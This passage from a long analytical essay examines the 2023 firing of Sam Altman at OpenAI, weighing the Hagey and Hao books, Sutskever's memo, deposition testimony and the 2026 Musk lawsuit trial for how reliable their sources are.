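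These beliefs alone did not turn Sutskever against Altman, who also wanted to build AGI. According to Hao's sources, Sutskever had come to think that Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making sound decisions about safety impossible. He told the independent directors that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". They had already found that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the Deployment Safety Board's rules.

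Sutskever was complaining about Altman, and he cared so much about Altman's honesty because of what he thought OpenAI was about to create. Huet's tentative suggestion about Sutskever's safety beliefs was therefore partly right, but it left out his complaint about research and how much his worries about safety were worries about Altman.

Hao also gives a simpler explanation of why Sutskever changed sides. When it looked as though OpenAI might fall apart, he began pleading with the other directors to reconsider. If he had acted to protect OpenAI's work on AGI, destroying the company would have defeated the purpose. Huet's suggestions about staff pressure and his own position may also be true.

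### Ideology, money and conduct

Hagey and Hao both treat distrust of Altman as the immediate cause of the firing, and both put Sutskever and Murati at the centre of it. They also agree that the directors explained themselves badly and that money helped bring Altman back. Hao writes that some employees feared losing the chance to sell equity worth millions of dollars. The planned sale would have valued OpenAI at about $90 billion. Hagey said staff "figured our equity is worthless if Sam leaves", because investors had their relationships with him. Huet had inferred much the same in Part 5, so her account of the staff letter holds up well on this point.

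They disagree more about ideology. Hagey's excerpt opens with a private dinner in Los Angeles where Peter Thiel warned Altman about the influence of effective altruism at OpenAI, as The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* recounts. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger. But the incidents that follow are mostly about concealment, false statements and how Altman treated his staff. Mowshowitz worries that readers will remember the dinner and miss the rest. He had argued since 2023 that Altman's conduct was the real reason for the firing, so he had a stake in reading Hagey this way. Her list of incidents does support him.

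Hao presents ideology and money as the background that made Altman's conduct so consequential. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that ChatGPT's success set off a rush for funding that Sutskever could not control. It summarises his and Murati's complaint as being that Altman focused on paying the bills at the expense of transparency. Hao's larger argument is that a handful of powerful people were fighting over a technology that affects everyone. That argument would hold even if Altman had been perfectly honest, so it shouldn't count as further evidence that he wasn't.

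### How far the books confirm each other

A reporter who interviews hundreds of people can compare their stories and drop the ones nobody else supports. Hagey also heard from Altman and has called him "so much fun to talk to", which makes it harder to dismiss the damaging details she reports as hostility.

But only the six directors and a small number of senior executives knew what happened between Altman and the board, and many of them had reason to speak anonymously. If the same former director spoke to Bloomberg, the New York Times, Hagey and Hao, four matching reports would all rest on one person's account. Murati suspected that former directors were the Times's sources. Mowshowitz guessed that Murati was a major source for Hagey, though he said he had no inside knowledge. Readers could not tell whether either was right.

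The risk varies from claim to claim. Hao heard about the bunker from a researcher who was in the room, and two other people confirmed that Sutskever often mentioned one. Her account of Sutskever's loss of faith in Altman relies on "sources familiar with his thinking", which leaves unclear whether he told them himself. Hao also reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who left OpenAI in 2020, described Altman's tactics as "psychological abuse". Toner had attributed the same phrase to two executives who complained in 2023. The shared wording would support a long-running pattern if the Amodeis arrived at it separately, but it would be much weaker evidence if the phrase had been circulating among Altman's critics.

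## What sworn testimony and internal documents showed

Elon Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, unwind the for-profit company and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit (Ruwitch, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

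The lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure and money, but it forced people to answer questions about the firing under oath. A magistrate judge had ruled the firing relevant. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said the case was partly "about whether a jury believes the people who will testify" (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, while OpenAI's lawyers wanted the directors who fired him to look careless.

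### The Sutskever memo

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Sutskever in a deposition on 1 October 2025, and Sarah Eddy questioned him for OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had already been discussing Altman with the three independent directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo and sent it only to those three, using a form of disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

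On the first page Sutskever wrote that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermines his executives and pits them against one another. Sutskever answered "Termination" when Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He wouldn't call this planning, because it had not been feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". He confirmed Hagey's report that he had been waiting for such a moment, but said he had not spoken to her for the article. His answer also changes the story in Part 5. He had wanted Altman gone for most of a year or longer by the time Toner's paper came out, so the quarrel over the paper can't have turned him against Altman.

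Huet guessed that Sutskever might have been motivated by his beliefs about AI safety. The headings and passages that the lawyers read out are mostly about how Altman treated his executives. One section concerns the Deployment Safety Board, but there Sutskever complains that Altman lied about it. None of this suggests that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how dangerous AI was or how fast to build it.

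It fits better with Hao's account, in which Altman's conduct worried Sutskever because of what OpenAI was about to create. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes texts between Murati and Altman during the crisis that lend this some support. Murati told Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". She was paraphrasing the directors as a group, so the text can't show what Sutskever himself thought. By 2025 he seemed to doubt that anyone better would end up in charge. He testified that whoever runs AGI will most likely be skilled at handling power, and that choosing such a person will be much like choosing between politicians.

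### GPT-4 Turbo and the problem of shared sources

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, shows why their source matters.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined the company as general counsel, and found that what he and Altman said "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

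Sutskever put Murati's screenshots in the memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He never asked Kwon about it. Under Eddy's questioning, he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He said he had once thought he knew whether Altman wanted it to, but now realised he had only heard about it from someone else. McCauley confirmed in her own deposition that the charge was a factor in the firing, and said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect".

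Of Murati, Sutskever and McCauley, only Murati had spoken to Altman and Kwon about the alleged lie, so a reporter who hears the story from all three still has only one firsthand source. If Murati misunderstood either Altman or Kwon, the other two are wrong as well. Screenshots are more reliable than memory, but these also came from Murati, and a selection of messages can leave out context.

The charge may still be true. Murati knew first-hand what each man had told her, and she acted on the discrepancy at the time. But she also called the discrepancy a "misalignment", which could mean that Kwon gave Altman a vague answer and Altman took it as the answer he wanted. Kwon's account of what he told Altman would be the most useful evidence for settling this.

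Sutskever said the episode had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He was criticising his own method, but he did not withdraw the charge. When Eddy asked if he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. In the memo he had suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up.

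Other parts of the memo had even weaker support. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and he never checked it with Lightcap. He also repeated an allegation from Murati about Brockman's departure from Stripe. He said "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he hadn't checked it with Brockman.

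Ilya Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of one dispute. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, which supports Hagey's report that Altman promised both men control of research. Eddy asked Sutskever if he considered that lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected, and Sutskever never answered.

Second-hand evidence can also start to look first-hand as people repeat it. McCauley said in her deposition that, "as was being reported to me", employees were copying Altman's lying and a culture of deceit had developed. When her video played at the trial, The Verge's live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), quoted the passage without that qualifier, so a reader would think she was describing something she had seen.

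McCauley's deposition also gives a rough idea of how much of the directors' case depended on Murati. A lawyer asked McCauley about six matters, and she confirmed that each had added to the board's concerns.

| What McCauley confirmed | Who had first-hand knowledge | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | The directors | Whether he was obstructing them or simply preferred other candidates |
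| He said the DSB had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | The directors who heard him | Whether he knew this was wrong |
| He did not tell the board about the GPT-4 test in India | The directors | Whether he knew about the test in time to tell them |
| He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release | The directors | Whether he was obliged to |
| He said McCauley wanted Toner off the board | McCauley and the person he told | His exact words |
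| He said the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from DSB review | Murati, Kwon and Altman | What Kwon had told him |

Only the GPT-4 Turbo charge clearly reached the directors through Murati. The Startup Fund issue, which was not among the six, did not come from her either. Toner said D'Angelo was the director who heard about the fund at a dinner, and that Altman's ownership emerged when D'Angelo emailed the board to ask. So the memo's weaknesses count heavily against it, but less against the decision to fire Altman.

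### The attempts to remove Toner and D'Angelo

Sutskever, like Altman, disliked Toner's paper. He called it a strange thing for her to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed her possible departure with Altman and, at least at one point, "expressed support" for it. This makes Altman's campaign look more reasonable than it does in Part 5, because Sutskever, who later voted to fire him, had told him he agreed. It is less clear that Sutskever meant it, since he already wanted Altman gone and would have lost a likely vote if Toner left.

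The podcast did not name the director whose opinion Altman had allegedly invented, but it was McCauley. She confirmed under oath that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board. According to Field and Lopatto, he told Sutskever that she had said it. McCauley's testimony is much better evidence than Huet's unnamed source, because McCauley knows what she said. But Sutskever is the important witness to what Altman said, and when Eddy asked him about discussing Toner's removal with Altman, he did not remember the specifics.

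Before he tried to remove Toner, Altman had tried to remove another independent director, D'Angelo. Heath quotes Toner's testimony that in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo ran Quora, whose product Poe used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable if a director was closely involved with a company training its own frontier models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to raise that with D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had either not done so or complained only that Poe used Anthropic's models.

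Toner inferred that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse because D'Angelo had become a more active director. She had not heard the conversation between Altman and D'Angelo, but she took part in the email exchange, and the shift from one reason to another makes the stated reasons less convincing.

She described similar trouble over new directors. The board considered the AI safety experts Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds. She also said he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. He dropped the idea after Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo objected. Altman told the other directors about this plan, so the episode is weak evidence about his candour, but it helps explain why they doubted that he wanted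 independent oversight.

### A rushed decision and Sutskever's reversal

Sutskever thought the process leading to Altman's removal was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Hoffman had made a similar criticism on the podcast, but Sutskever was one of the four who voted for the firing. The criticism also applies to Sutskever himself, who wrote the memo without speaking to most of the people it named.

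Toner testified that the directors did not let Altman or Brockman give their side, did not pull their personnel files, and did not consult Microsoft or other investors. WilmerHale had already criticised the directors for not hearing from Altman. According to Field, all four directors signed Altman's termination document on 16 November, the day before they told him on a call.

McCauley raised a doubt about the independence of Bret Taylor, who later became board chair. She testified that Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the firing. She also recalled, with less certainty, that Taylor had told D'Angelo he had known Altman for a very long time and might have a conflict of interest. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's independence.

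Sutskever said he changed sides "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the firing either way. His explanation confirms Hao's account and is more definite than the possibilities Huet offered.

Molo suspected that money had played a part. A text from Lightcap during the crisis implied that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday after the firing, he was not concerned about losing his equity. People don't always know how much money affects their judgement, but he had been willing to risk those shares when he voted to fire Altman.

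Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. By the time of the trial, his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. His criticism of the directors' process suited OpenAI, so it deserves some caution, but his evidence about the memo went against the company's interests.

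The directors also disagreed about what OpenAI's mission required. Sutskever remembered executives warning at the meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

That same weekend, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that Toner told the directors on a call about a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership, and that they then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", but he said the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Toner testified that they had also discussed making Dario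 Amodei OpenAI's chief executive, and called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

Eddy asked Sutskever about links between Toner, the funder Open Philanthropy and Anthropic's founders, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to use the merger talks to cast doubt on the directors' motives. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He said the talks took place after the firing, when the directors urgently needed someone to run the company, and that he had heard only speculation about any other contact from Anthropic that month. The talks show that the directors were willing to give up OpenAI's independence, but not that they fired Altman in order to do so.

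### The trial

In early May 2026, jurors in Oakland watched video testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley. Toner said the firing had "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Shivon Zilis, who was a director when ChatGPT launched, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about not being told of the launch, according to the same live blog (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children, so she was hardly neutral, though she had sent Altman a sympathetic text after his firing. If she is right, the directors objected at the time rather than inventing the grievance later to justify firing him. Toner said the news had not surprised her, because she was used to the board "not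 being very informed about things".

Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She was concerned that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also said that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust, that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that she had wanted Altman back. She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, but her testimony is hard to attribute to hostility because she worked for his return at the time.

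Toner said scathingly that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's texts also answer part of Mowshowitz's complaint that the directors had not told her why they fired Altman. Early on the Monday morning, she texted Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons".

Sutskever testified in person on 11 May. He confirmed that he had written the memo and said he had signed the staff letter to try to save the company.

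Altman testified the next day. Molo began by asking if he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so, then changed his answer to yes, according to Quartz (2026). Asked if he always told the truth, he said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." He acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him a liar. Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he did not know what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reports. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said.

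Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise, and said the board had offered little justification beyond claiming he had not been forthcoming. He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said in testimony quoted by California Insider. He said he felt bad about the misunderstandings and had only been trying to make safe AI and distribute it to humanity.

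Altman's denial is about his intentions, which Toner and McCauley could not know. Still, "misunderstandings" is a very general answer to specific charges. It could explain a mistake about the GPT-4 approvals, but it is less convincing for the remark about McCauley, unless she had said something he could honestly have taken to mean she wanted Toner to leave.

Altman said he had returned at the board's invitation, because he cared about the mission and the people. Molo pressed him on his conditions, which included replacing the directors. Altman's texts with Murati suggest that he believed the directors wanted him back, and show that he bargained hard over the terms. When she told him that the directors were sure he had to go, he asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and he offered to walk away if that would help. But he had also told her that he and Nadella had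 rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept.

On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That finding did not require the jurors to decide whether Altman had lied to his board.
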